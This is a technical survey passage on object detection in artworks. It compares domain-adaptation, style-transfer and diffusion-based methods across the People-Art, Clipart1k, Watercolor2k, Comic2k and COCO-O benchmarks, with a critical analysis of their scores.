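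In Springstein and Althaus's breakdown, tuning on People-Art raised AP50:95 by almost 12 points but average recall only from 67 to 70. Average recall is the share of people found when even low-confidence boxes count, averaged over the same ten overlap cut-offs. The photo-trained detector was therefore already finding most of the people, and it lost points mainly by ranking false or poorly placed boxes too high. Almost all of the gain was on large figures, where AP50:95 rose from 33 to 46. The score stayed at 21 for medium-sized figures and never exceeded 7 for small ones.

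Newer detectors did not close the gap between training on photographs and training on art. In 2016, the photo-tuned VGG16 scored 27% lower on AP50 than the art-tuned one. In 2022, the photo-trained transformer scored 30% lower than the one tuned on People-Art. Better networks did narrow the gap in Crowley and Zisserman's results on oil paintings, but their paintings were closer to photographs and their task was classification.

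GLIP, the open-vocabulary detector in *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing*, reached an AP50:95 of 56 with the single word "person" as its prompt and no training on People-Art, 12 points above the best art-tuned transformer. This score isn't comparable with the 59 from 2016, which is an AP50. GLIP's AP50 is very probably above 73.8, since every other detector with both scores has an AP50 at least 1.6 times its AP50:95. For comparison, the best AP50 for people in COCO photographs was about 85 in 2021.

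People were not a new class for GLIP, however, because it had trained on photographs with labelled boxes. The captioned web images in its training data may also have included some pictures from WikiArt.

The same study illustrates GLIP's progress on abstraction with *The Bull*, a series of Picasso lithographs that begins with a lifelike animal and ends with a few lines. In 2021, a Fast R-CNN trained on COCO found a "cow" in only three of the drawings (COCO has no class for bulls). In 2023, GLIP labelled every one of them a bull. However, this is a single famous series, and the web has many copies of it with the word "bull" in the title.

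## Adapting detectors to clipart, watercolours and comics

People-Art covers many styles but only one class. To test several classes, *Cross-Domain Weakly-Supervised Object Detection through Progressive Domain Adaptation* (Inoue, Furuta and colleagues, 2018) introduced three datasets of pictures that usually contain several objects. All their classes come from PASCAL VOC, so a detector trained on VOC photographs needs no new class list. The last column of the table gives the relative drops that *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported for these datasets.

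| Dataset | Images | Classes | Labelled objects | Share that are people | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart1k | 1,000 | 20 | 3,165 | 37% | 59.8% |
| Watercolor2k | 2,000 | 6 | 3,315 | 75% | 39.1% |
| Comic2k | 2,000 | 6 | 6,389 | 86% | 71.5% |

For Clipart1k, the Tokyo group took images from an existing dataset and searched two clipart websites for 205 kinds of scene, such as "pasture". Searching for scenes instead of objects gave them more complex backgrounds. The watercolours and comics come from BAM!, a collection of millions of artworks from the portfolio site Behance, with labels for medium and content that are right 80% to 90% of the time. Their six classes are bicycle, bird, car, cat, dog and person. The group left out BAM!'s oil paintings because they usually show one person in the centre, which would make detection trivial, and the Picasso paintings have much the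 same weakness.

Mao and colleagues also measured how far each dataset is from photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features for two sets of images. Watercolours are the closest, at 113, and have the smallest drop. Clipart and comics are almost equally far away, at 148 and 147, but the drop on comics is 12 points larger, so this distance does not fully explain why comics are harder.

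### Translating photographs and guessing boxes

Inoue and colleagues assumed that a user has photographs with bounding boxes, but only a list of the classes present in each artwork. They started with SSD300, a one-pass detector trained on 16,551 VOC photographs, and fine-tuned it twice.

The first step translates the photographs into the target style with CycleGAN, a pair of networks that can be trained without photographs and drawings of the same scene. One network turns photographs into clipart, the other turns clipart into photographs, and training penalises any change in a picture that has passed through both. The objects stay in place during translation, so the original bounding boxes still apply. The translated images are imperfect, because CycleGAN changes colour and texture but keeps most of the edges.

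In the second step, the group ran the fine-tuned detector on real artworks and turned its best guesses into training labels, called pseudo-labels. If a drawing is labelled "dog" and "person", the program keeps only the most confident box for each and discards the rest, including a confident "sheep" box, because "sheep" is not among the labels. It then fine-tunes the detector on the boxes it kept. These boxes are less reliable than the accurate ones from the first step, but they are on real clipart instead of unconvincing imitations.

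The group used half of each dataset for training and half for testing. The scores here and below are mean AP at 50% overlap.

| Training of SSD300 | Clipart1k | Watercolor2k | Comic2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 26.8 | 49.6 | 24.9 |
| Plus translated photographs | 38.0 | 50.4 | 29.8 |
| Plus pseudo-labels | 36.4 | 54.0 | 32.9 |
| Plus both | 46.0 | 54.3 | 37.2 |
| Plus true boxes on the artworks | 55.4 | 58.4 | 46.4 |

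The last row is the control. Using both steps closed 67% of the gap between the first and last rows for clipart, 57% for comics and 53% for watercolours.

Translation alone closed 39% of the gap for clipart, 23% for comics and only 9% for watercolours. Watercolours may have gained little because they already resemble photographs. Comics are about as far from photographs as clipart is, but they may have gained less because CycleGAN keeps the outlines of photographed people and animals, whereas comic artists exaggerate them.

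The pseudo-labels are also poorly suited to comics. The program keeps only one box per class in each image, but Comic2k images contain an average of 1.1 classes and 3.2 objects. Roughly two out of three objects therefore get no box, and the detector learns to treat them as background. In clipart, which averages 1.7 classes and 3.2 objects per image, nearly half the objects get no box. Inoue and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

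The second step needed the image-level labels. When the group withheld them and kept only the most confident box in each image, the score on clipart fell from 26.8 to 25.3, and from 38.0 to 32.7 when the detector had first trained on translated photographs. An error analysis on clipart animals and vehicles suggests that the photo-trained detector mostly confused objects with other classes or with background, and less often misjudged their edges. A list of the classes present removes many of these confusions. *Informative and Consistent Correspondence Mining for Cross Domain Weakly Supervised Object Detection* (2021) makes a similar point, but criticizes the 2018 method for still adapting to the new style as a whole.

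Noisy labels can also work if there are enough of them. Adding 15,814 more BAM! watercolours with uncorrected labels raised the score to 59.1, slightly above the 58.4 from 1,000 watercolours with true boxes. Adding 50,790 more comics in the same way raised the comics score to 42.2, still below the 46.4 from comics with true boxes.

On clipart, both steps together added 19 points for SSD300, 14 for YOLOv2 and 9 for Faster R-CNN, although the three detectors started within about a point of one another. Inoue and colleagues suspect that SSD300 is less affected by inaccurate boxes because its training randomly zooms in and out of the images.

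### Aligning the features of photographs and art

Most later methods drop the image-level labels and use only unlabelled artworks alongside the labelled photographs. One family tries to make the detector's features the same for photographs and artworks, so that what it learns from the photographs also applies to the artworks. It adds a small network, the domain classifier, that predicts from an image's features whether the image is a photograph or an artwork. Training improves the classifier's predictions while adjusting the detector's features to make the classifier fail. The detector is also trained to keep finding objects in the labelled photographs.

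Inoue and colleagues tried an adversarial method whose aim was similar to that of the earlier linear methods that failed on Photo-Art-50. It raised SSD300's score on clipart only from 26.8 to 27.4.

Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2018) argue in *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* that full alignment, which trains a network to make the features of whole images from both domains indistinguishable, is a mistake in detection. Clipart differs from photographs in how many objects a picture contains and how they are laid out, and full alignment forces the network to discard information about these differences that it needs to find the objects. In their experiments, full alignment lowered a Faster R-CNN's score from 27.8 to 25.6 on Clipart1k and from 77.5 to 73.6 on photographs.

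They therefore aligned only the images that already resemble those of the other kind. If p is the probability that the domain classifier gives to the correct answer, the usual loss is −log p. They used

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p, with γ = 5

A clipart scene that looks nothing like a photograph might have p = 0.9, and one that could pass for a photograph p = 0.5. The second scene counts about seven times as much as the first under the usual loss and about 20,000 times as much under the modified loss, so with the modified loss the first has almost no effect on training. This change alone raised the score from 25.6 to 36.4.

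They also matched low-level features such as colour and texture, this time fully, since doing so should not change what an object is. Together with a step that stabilizes training, this brought the score to 38.1. The low-level matching contributed only 0.6 points, even though texture is a large part of the difference between a photograph and a drawing. This may be because it was added last, after the alignment of whole images had already dealt with much of the texture.

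### A teacher that sees photographs

In the other family, which includes Springstein and Althaus's detector for People-Art, a teacher network labels the artworks for a student, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Deng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Mean Teacher for Cross-domain Object Detection*, found that the teacher is biased towards photographs, because only the photographs have true boxes, and so labels the artworks badly. They confirmed this by using CycleGAN to translate the artworks into photograph-like versions, on which the teacher generally did better than on the originals.

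They solved this by showing the teacher the photograph-like version of each artwork and the student the original. A dog is in the same place in both versions, so the teacher's box is still valid for the student. The student also trains on photographs translated into the artistic style, as in the Tokyo group's first step. An extra branch of the network gives more weight to regions that fit the current model.

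This method scored 44.1 on Clipart1k and 58.1 on Watercolor2k without any labels on the art. Inoue and colleagues had reached 46.0 and 54.3 with image-level labels and a different detector, but their Faster R-CNN reached only 34.9 on Clipart1k. Better pseudo-labels can therefore replace much of the information in image-level labels, though part of the difference may come from a stronger network.

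### Adaptation or a better backbone?

Among the highest published scores are those of He, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Domain Teacher*, who combined a Faster R-CNN student with a teacher built from an image-generating diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. To use it as a feature extractor, the program adds noise to a picture:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

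Here a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The program passes the noisy picture through the model, whose weights stay frozen, and records the activations of its middle layers. It repeats this at five noise levels and trains a small detector on the combined features, using only photographs. This detector then labels the artworks for the student, taking about 0.8 seconds per image. The finished system doesn't use this detector, so it is as fast as an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

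The student, which used a ResNet-101 backbone to extract features, scored 55.6 on clipart, 50.2 on comics and 63.7 on watercolours. The same detector trained only on photographs scored 28.3, 19.0 and 42.1.

In comics, AP rose most for people, by 49 points from 26.8 to 75.9, above the 70.1 that Inoue and colleagues obtained with true boxes. The other five classes gained between 25 and 32 points each, and the APs for birds, cats and dogs ended between 32 and 39. Comic2k contains 5,500 people but only 270 birds, so the student has many more examples of people to learn from.

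He and colleagues also tried other backbones on Clipart1k, which helps to separate the effect of adaptation from that of pretraining.

| Backbone | Trained on photographs | Trained on 500 boxed clipart images | Trained on photographs and adapted | Gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 28.3 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 27.3 |
| ViT-Base | 28.6 | 31.5 | 41.7 | 13.1 |
| Swin-Base | 32.2 | 51.6 | 46.6 | 14.4 |
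| GLIP (Swin-Tiny) | 39.8 | 55.6 | 49.5 | 9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 44.1 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 15.4 |
| Frozen diffusion model | 47.4 | 43.9 | – | – |

(He and colleagues print the ConvNeXt gain as 18.4, but their own scores give 15.4.)

Replacing ResNet-101 with ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, added 15.8 points before any adaptation, and adapting ConvNeXt added about as much, 15.4 points. Adaptation added much more to ResNet-101, but part of this gain came from pretraining, because the teacher was a large pretrained model that scored 47.4 by itself. Self-training without the diffusion teacher and the running average brought ResNet-101 to 41.9. That is 13.6 points above training on photographs alone, about half of the full gain. Learning from unlabelled clipart thus seems to add roughly 10 to 15 points, and a stronger pretrained model seems to add a similar amount.

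After adaptation, ResNet-101 outscored the newer ViT, Swin and GLIP backbones. It was the default in these experiments, so the training settings may suit it best.

Underpowered baselines have also led researchers to overestimate how well adaptation methods perform, according to *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024). Kay, Haucke and colleagues also criticize inconsistent implementations, which prevent transparent comparisons, and outdated backbones, which make the results less general. Weak baselines may be a problem on these datasets too. Without adaptation, He and colleagues' ResNet-101 detector scored 42.1 on watercolours and 19.0 on comics, while the much simpler SSD300 had scored 49.6 and 24.9 in 2018. Measured from the SSD300 baseline, the gain on watercolours would be 14 points instead of 22.

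Other recent work skips adaptation. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a light detector on top of a frozen, general-purpose backbone and reports much better results than earlier detectors on COCO-O, a benchmark that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches. Adaptation is still useful when someone has a large collection in a single style, such as a comics archive, and needs a small, fast detector for it.

### Few motorbikes and different splits

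The three datasets are small, and some classes have very few examples. Clipart1k contains 17 motorbikes, so the test half has about eight. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the AP for motorbikes ranges from 52 to 98 across the adapted detectors, so this class alone can shift the mean over 20 classes by more than 2 points.

Watercolor2k has only 27 bicycles, but they determine a sixth of the score. Deng and colleagues' method scored 58.1 on this dataset, and the rival method CDG scored 59.7. CDG's AP for bicycles was 97.7 against 88.2, and this 9.5-point difference, divided by six, accounts for its whole lead. The ranking therefore depended on about thirteen bicycles in the test set. Averaging over several random splits, as Cai and colleagues did for Photo-Art-50, would reduce this problem.

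Researchers also divide the images differently. Inoue and colleagues train on 500 clipart images and test on the other 500, as do He and colleagues. Saito and colleagues use all 1,000 images for both unlabelled training and testing, so their detector has already learned from the test images, though not from their labels. *DA-Mamba* (2025) describes Watercolor2k as 1,000 images split in half, although the dataset has 2,000. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) tests on all 1,000 clipart images and trains on 95,279 COCO photographs in addition to the VOC ones. Scores from these setups are not strictly comparable, even when the dataset name is the same.

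The datasets cover few classes, which limits what they can show. Watercolor2k and Comic2k have no furniture classes, although performance dropped most for chairs and tables on Crowley and Zisserman's oil paintings. Mao and colleagues consider even the 20 VOC classes too few for modern detectors.

Another problem with large pretrained models is that they may have trained on the test images. Openclipart, Pixabay and Behance are public websites, so models trained on web images may have trained on the same drawings, sometimes with captions that name the objects. Mao and colleagues raise this possibility for large pretrained detectors in general. In the table above, GLIP with a small Swin-Tiny backbone scored 39.8 on clipart without adaptation, while the larger Swin-Base, pretrained only on ImageNet, scored 32.2. GLIP's lead could come from better general features learned from a larger training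 set or from clipart in that set, and these scores are not enough to tell which.

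## Training on photographs repainted by style transfer

Inoue and colleagues translated photographs into one known style at a time, such as clipart. This approach works poorly for a museum whose collection mixes dozens of styles. An alternative is to repaint labelled photographs in thousands of randomly chosen styles, so that a detector cannot learn to depend on specific colours or textures. The idea grew out of research on texture bias, the tendency of neural networks to classify objects by surface pattern, whereas people rely on shape.

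### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether CNNs recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as researchers commonly assumed, or mostly by texture. They first tested four CNNs on silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. That result is ambiguous, because the networks might need texture or might have done badly only because they had never trained on drawings.

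They therefore made images that look more like photographs but whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, such as animal skin, from sixteen classes. All four networks had classified these correctly. A style-transfer program combined them into 1,280 new images, including a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of sixteen icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

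The measure is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. If a network's answer matches the shape on 200 images, the texture on 600 and neither on 480, its shape bias is 200 out of 800, or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 96%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet photographs, had 43% (AlexNet), 31% (GoogLeNet), 22% (ResNet-50) and 17% (VGG-16).

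Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. Each object keeps its outline, but its texture no longer indicates its class. Training ResNet-50 on this set, Stylized-ImageNet, raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network trained on repainted images had the correct class among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on repainted images by the same measure. They concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data rather than the network's design.

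A network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels served as a check that the repainting removes texture cues. It reached 70% accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% on the repainted version.

The benefit for detection was smaller and depended on how the backbone was trained. Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 70.6 on PASCAL VOC photographs with a backbone trained only on repainted images, compared with 70.7 with the ordinary backbone. Training the backbone on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning it on photographs raised the AP50 to 75.1.

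### How far texture bias explains failures on art

The cue-conflict images may exaggerate the bias. Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, so the texture cue takes up far more pixels than the outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the background of these images, first masked to white, was gradually restored. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture images also contain bits of contour. They also suspect that the icons, which were silhouettes, steered people towards shape.

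Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted global shape by cutting images into nine squares and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 squares. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Twenty people took the same test as the networks, this time choosing from written class names. The table gives the share of original accuracy that the people and each network kept.

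| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP (image-text model) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that the older networks rely mostly on local shape. But the comparison is uneven, because by the group's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. The network's small loss under smoothing may therefore be partly due to the texture that remained.

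The disagreement matters less for art than it first appears. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture", which others might call repeated local shape. Both experiments suggest that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends on small patterns more than people do. An artist who turns fur into a few pencil strokes changes those patterns, whether we call them texture or local shape.

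It is less certain that more shape bias means better recognition of art. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Their tests included cartoons, paintings, toys and sketches. Neither shape bias nor any other bias they measured reliably predicted how well a network generalized, and the networks with more shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. They also cite a training method that raised shape bias without making networks more robust to image corruptions such as noise. Repainted photographs may therefore help because they are varied, whether or not the network learns to rely on shape.

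### How a program repaints a photograph

The usual tool is adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). Earlier programs either optimized each new picture separately, which is slow, or could handle only a limited set of styles. AdaIN accepts any painting as the style and is nearly a thousand times faster than optimization, which makes it practical to repaint a whole dataset.

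The method uses the finding that simple statistics of a network's filter responses carry much of a picture's style. The program passes both the photograph and the painting through the early layers of VGG-19, a CNN trained on photographs. Each filter gives a grid of responses, one per position. For each filter, the program calculates

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is the photograph's grid, y is the painting's, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. A second network, the decoder, then turns the adjusted grids back into a picture.

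Suppose one filter responds to the photograph with 9, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions, which gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. For the painting, the same filter has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, perhaps because it responds to thick brush strokes. The response of 9 is 5 above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 6 × 5/3 + 10 = 20. The others become 4, 8 and 8. The new responses have the same mean and standard deviation as the painting's, but the strongest is still at the first position and the weakest at the second, so the layout of the photograph is preserved.

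As with Inoue and colleagues' translated photographs, the original boxes therefore still fit.

### StyleCOCO and the People-Art result

David Kadish, Sebastian Risi and Anders Sundnes Løvlie of the IT University of Copenhagen applied the method to detecting people in *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*. They first tried the simplest version, a Faster R-CNN with a backbone trained on Stylized-ImageNet. It did not perform significantly better than one with an ordinary backbone. The result resembles the scores of 70.6 and 70.7 on VOC photographs, and suggests that a shape-biased backbone alone is not enough.

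They then took the detector's own training images, the photographs in COCO that contain people, and repainted each one once at full strength. The styles came from Painter by Numbers, the collection of paintings that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The result, StyleCOCO, has 58,672 training images with 239,845 labelled people, compared with 1,324 labelled people in People-Art's training set.

Kadish and colleagues left out photographs without people because they thought the background around people provided enough negative examples. But Westlake and colleagues had gained four to nine points by including art without people in a detector's training. Kadish and colleagues did not test whether photographs without people would bring a similar gain.

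Their detector was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-152 backbone pre-trained on ImageNet. They froze three of the backbone's five groups of layers and trained the other two on StyleCOCO. The frozen groups kept the filters they had learned from photographs, so only the later layers could adapt to painted texture. This choice fits Westlake and colleagues' finding that early layers transfer well to art, but the Copenhagen group does not report comparing different numbers of frozen groups.

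In the only ablation, the group trained seven detectors on 1,000 to 58,672 repainted images and tested each on People-Art. Scores rose steeply up to about 10,000 images and slowly after that. In one example they show, the detectors trained on few images drew far too many boxes, and those trained on more images drew fewer. Going from 32,000 images to the full set lowered AP50 by 0.4 points but raised AP75, the AP at 75% overlap, by 2 points. The extra images seem to have improved the fit of the boxes more than the number of people found.

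The full set gave an AP50 of 0.68 without any labels from People-Art, compared with the previous best of 0.58. AP75 was only 0.33, so many of the boxes were loose.

Style transfer accounts for only part of the ten-point difference, because the earlier 0.58 came from an older detector with a smaller backbone and far fewer labelled people to train on. There is no control in which the same Faster R-CNN was trained on the same COCO photographs before repainting. Springstein and Althaus later trained a detection transformer on photographs, and it scored 0.51 on People-Art. This suggests that repainting adds a good deal, but the two detectors differ in other ways.

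The training images were also closer to the test paintings than "no labelled art" suggests, because Painter by Numbers, the source of the styles, takes most of its images from WikiArt, and so do 41 of the 43 styles in People-Art. Some test paintings may therefore have supplied styles for the training images. They could have passed on only colours and textures, not the positions of figures, but this may still have made the test easier than one on art from elsewhere. Kadish and colleagues propose using unlabelled images from the target collection as styles, which they may already have done to some extent by accident.

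### What repainting cannot change

AdaIN adjusts how strongly filters respond, but does not move anything in the image. A photographed table repainted in the style of a medieval panel keeps the camera's perspective, whereas a medieval painter might have tilted the tabletop towards the viewer. The method also does not add poses missing from the photographs, rearrange a face as a cubist would, or reduce an arm to a single line. It imitates denotational style but leaves projective style unchanged, in the terms Westlake and colleagues took from Willats.

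The method also cannot create labelled examples of things that nobody has photographed. Ramos, Gonthier and colleagues (2024), in *No Annotations for Object Detection in Art through Stable Diffusion*, observe that transfer from photographs works reasonably well across differences of style but less well for classes such as dragons and angels. Repainting COCO could in principle give training images for all 80 of its classes, as Kadish and colleagues suggest, but those classes do not include angels.

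The errors they show partly fit these limits. The detector missed highly abstract figures, and they attribute these misses to body shapes that never occurred in training. In one faint figure with a white gap in the middle of the body, the detector put separate boxes around the head, the lower body and the whole person.

Other errors have little to do with shape. In two busy scenes, the detector missed many people and placed boxes almost at random, and elsewhere it struggled with people partly hidden behind others. Crowds and overlapping figures are hard to detect in photographs too. The detector also did badly on *At the Shore* by Kiyokata Kaburagi, an artist of the Japanese shin-hanga print movement. The group attributes this to the Western bias of the style paintings. Projection could be another cause, because Japanese prints often depart from linear perspective, and adding Japanese paintings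 to the style set would not fix that. These few selected pictures don't show how common each kind of failure is.

### Repainting compared with a better backbone

Mao and colleagues provide the control that the People-Art experiment lacks. They compared detectors with and without style-transfer augmentation on COCO-O, their benchmark of unusual images in 80 classes, and scored them by AP50:95. Starting from the same basic detector, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, they also tried stronger backbones and more pretraining.

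| Change to the detector | COCO photographs | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Style-transfer augmentation | 36.7 | 20.4 | +4.1 |
| Backbone pre-trained on a larger ImageNet | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.2 |
| Detector pre-trained on a second set of boxed photographs | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.3 |
| Swin-T backbone | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.9 |
| PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |

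Style transfer added 4 points on COCO-O and lowered the score on photographs by 0.7. It helped more on COCO-O than either kind of extra pretraining with photographs, but PVTv2-B2, a newer transformer backbone, added more than twice as much. Relative to their photograph scores, the two changes are about equally effective. The newer backbone also improves results on photographs, while repainting helps specifically with unusual images. Combining them might help more than either alone, but Mao and colleagues did not report that experiment. One of the six kinds of image in COCO-O is photographs in bad weather, so the averages don't measure performance on art alone.

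A later paper, *Phrase Grounding-based Style Transfer for Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2024), did combine repainting with a large pretrained model, the open-vocabulary detector GLIP. The method trains on VOC photographs and sets the style with phrases made of the class and the medium, such as "dog, clipart". It needs no paintings, but the user has to know the target style and name it. On Clipart1k and Watercolor2k, its scores matched or exceeded those of adaptation methods that had trained on unlabelled images from the test style. The paper attributes these results to both GLIP and the style step.

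### Artworks generated by diffusion models

Diffusion models could in principle remove some of AdaIN's limits, because they can draw new shapes when they generate a picture from a text prompt. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested this on DomainNet, a classification dataset with 345 classes in six kinds of image. The training set had only 20 photographs per class, plus images generated from prompts such as "a painting image of a dog". Accuracy rose considerably on clipart, paintings and sketches, but little on quickdraw, which consists of very simple line drawings.

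The paper attributes the difference to the generator's better knowledge of the first three styles, and describes the target images as completely unseen in training. That is true of the classifier but overstated for the method as a whole, because the prompts named each style and the generator had presumably learned it from real art. The Quickdraw result suggests that generated images help least with drawings far from what the generator can produce, as stick figures may be.

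Detection is harder because generated objects need boxes. *Data Augmentation via Latent Diffusion Models for Detecting Smell-Related Objects* (Sheta, Zinnen and colleagues, 2025) uses ODOR, a set of about 4,700 historical artworks with boxes around things such as flowers and food. Some classes are very rare. Lobsters, for example, have fewer than 20 labelled examples. For each labelled object, the method extracts an edge map, and a diffusion model paints a new object along the same edges, using a prompt like "oil painting of lobster on canvas". The new object then goes back in the old box. For rare classes, the method also places generated objects on blank canvases and fills in a background, until each class has at least 1,000 examples.

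Adding these images raised the detector's AP50:95 from 16.3 to 17.4. The gain is small, though larger than the variation between training runs, and it took 384 GPU hours. Three other ways of repainting parts of the pictures with a diffusion model lowered the score to between 13.9 and 15.9. Before the group balanced the classes, a detector trained only on the images with replaced objects scored 3.0, so the generated objects were a very poor substitute for real ones.

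Like AdaIN, following the edges preserves the outline. Here the outlines come from real paintings, so they already include the artists' distortions. But the method needs labelled art, a requirement Kadish and colleagues avoided.

Diffusion models have improved object detection in art more when used as part of the detector than when used to make training images. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) describes a detector that uses the internal features of the image generator Stable Diffusion and trains only on photographs. Its AP50 was 58.3 on Clipart1k, 51.9 on Comic2k and 68.4 on Watercolor2k. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison that also trained without target images scored 38.9, 33.2 and 57.4. The same design with a later version of Stable Diffusion scored five to seven points lower than the main version.

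This is pretraining rather than repainting, and the generator had probably been trained on a lot of art. Ramos and colleagues rely on such training in their own system, which finds objects in paintings using Stable Diffusion's internal links between words and image regions.

Such a detector is large, however, and its ability is hard to transfer to an ordinary one. Guidance from the diffusion detector during training, still without any art, improved a standard detector by 12 to 14 points, but only to 40.8 on clipart and 29.7 on comics. *Boosting Domain Generalized and Adaptive Detection with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same problem with a newer version of this approach, whose guided detector scored 0.3 points lower on clipart than the earlier one. It suggests that guidance given only on photographs may fail when the gap to the unseen style is very large.

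## Eighty everyday classes in six media: the COCO-O benchmark

The clipart, watercolour and comic datasets cover at most twenty classes, and People-Art covers only one. Developers of modern detectors mostly compare them on COCO, whose photographs show eighty everyday classes. Mao and colleagues wanted to know whether the steady rise in COCO scores came from better detection or only from a closer fit to COCO's test photographs. In 2023 they released COCO-O, a test set of 6,782 web images with 26,624 labelled boxes. It uses COCO's eighty classes, so a detector trained on COCO can run on it unchanged.

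### Six kinds of image, ordered by detail

The group used a scale of how much of an object's colour, texture and shape an image keeps. They divided it into six levels and chose one kind of image, or domain, for each. Photographs taken in rain, snow or fog keep the most detail, and line drawings keep the least.

The COCO-O images came from web searches that combined a domain and a class, such as "cartoon" and "dog". Most results showed a single object in the centre, which is easy to locate, so a second or third class was added to the query. Searches for odd combinations, such as a bowl and a television in fog, used several search engines.

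The table gives the mean AP50:95 (mAP) of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on COCO photographs. This detector scored 37.4 on COCO's test photographs.

| Domain, from most detail to least | Images | Boxes | Boxes per image | mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (rain, snow, fog) | 961 | 4,509 | 4.7 | 25.1 | 33% |
| Painting (mostly watercolours) | 954 | 4,879 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 38% |
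| Handmade objects (origami, toys, sculpture) | 961 | 3,266 | 3.4 | 16.3 | 56% |
| Cartoon (2D and 3D animation) | 1,996 | 8,774 | 4.4 | 13.9 | 63% |
| Tattoo | 918 | 1,489 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 73% |
| Sketch (line drawings) | 992 | 3,707 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 74% |

The average over the six domains is 16.4, a relative drop of about 56%. The order of the drops exactly matches the ranking of the domains by detail. Six domains can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance, but the ranking and the results appeared in the same paper and may not be independent.

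The gaps between domains are very uneven. The detector scored only 1.8 points lower on paintings than on bad weather, but 7 points lower on handmade objects than on paintings. Its scores on tattoos and sketches were 0.3 points apart, and which of the two is harder depends on the detector. With a stronger backbone, PVTv2-B2, the same detector scored 16.3 on sketches and only 13.0 on tattoos. Mao and colleagues describe both as the hardest domains because they have lost important features such as colour. Most of the detectors in their main comparison scored below 13 on tattoos.

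### What else differs between the domains

Without the weather photographs, the baseline detector's average falls from 16.4 to 14.7. Handmade objects are a special case because a photograph of a clay dog has the camera's perspective and real light and shadow, and differs from a photograph of a real dog only in the object's material and some of its shape.

A low score in one domain can have causes unrelated to the amount of detail. Snow hides parts of bicycles, fog hides distant cars, and tattoos bend with the body. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), which used COCO-O to test detectors that take text prompts, also lists blur, unusual poses and small objects among the benchmark's challenges.

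Paintings also contain about three times as many labelled objects per image as tattoos. Having fewer objects should make tattoos easier, so crowding cannot explain their low score. Single-object images are about 5% more common in COCO-O than in COCO, but when the group deleted some of them at random, the average score barely changed.

The small number of tattoos makes their score less reliable. The eighty classes share 1,489 boxes, or about 19 per class, and mAP gives every class the same weight. The group tried to keep the classes balanced by controlling how many images they took from each search, but tattoos of some objects, such as microwaves, are rare.

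The domain names are also broader than their contents. The paintings are mostly watercolours, so it makes sense that their relative drop is close to the 39% on Watercolor2k. This drop is weak evidence of how detectors would do on cubist paintings. The cartoons include 3D animation, which can have shading and perspective much like a photograph's. They also include characters from *The Powerpuff Girls* and *Dora the Explorer*, which are labelled as people but which most detectors miss.

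COCO-O has no training images, so it can't show how well a detector trained on sketches would do on sketches. Some of the 74% drop may occur because sketches are hard for any detector, even one trained on them. Mao and colleagues compared detectors with one another, using effective robustness.

### Working out effective robustness

The group fitted a straight line to the COCO and COCO-O scores of eleven older detectors. The slope was 0.45, which means that these detectors typically kept a little under half of their score. The effective robustness of any other detector is its distance from that line:

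effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

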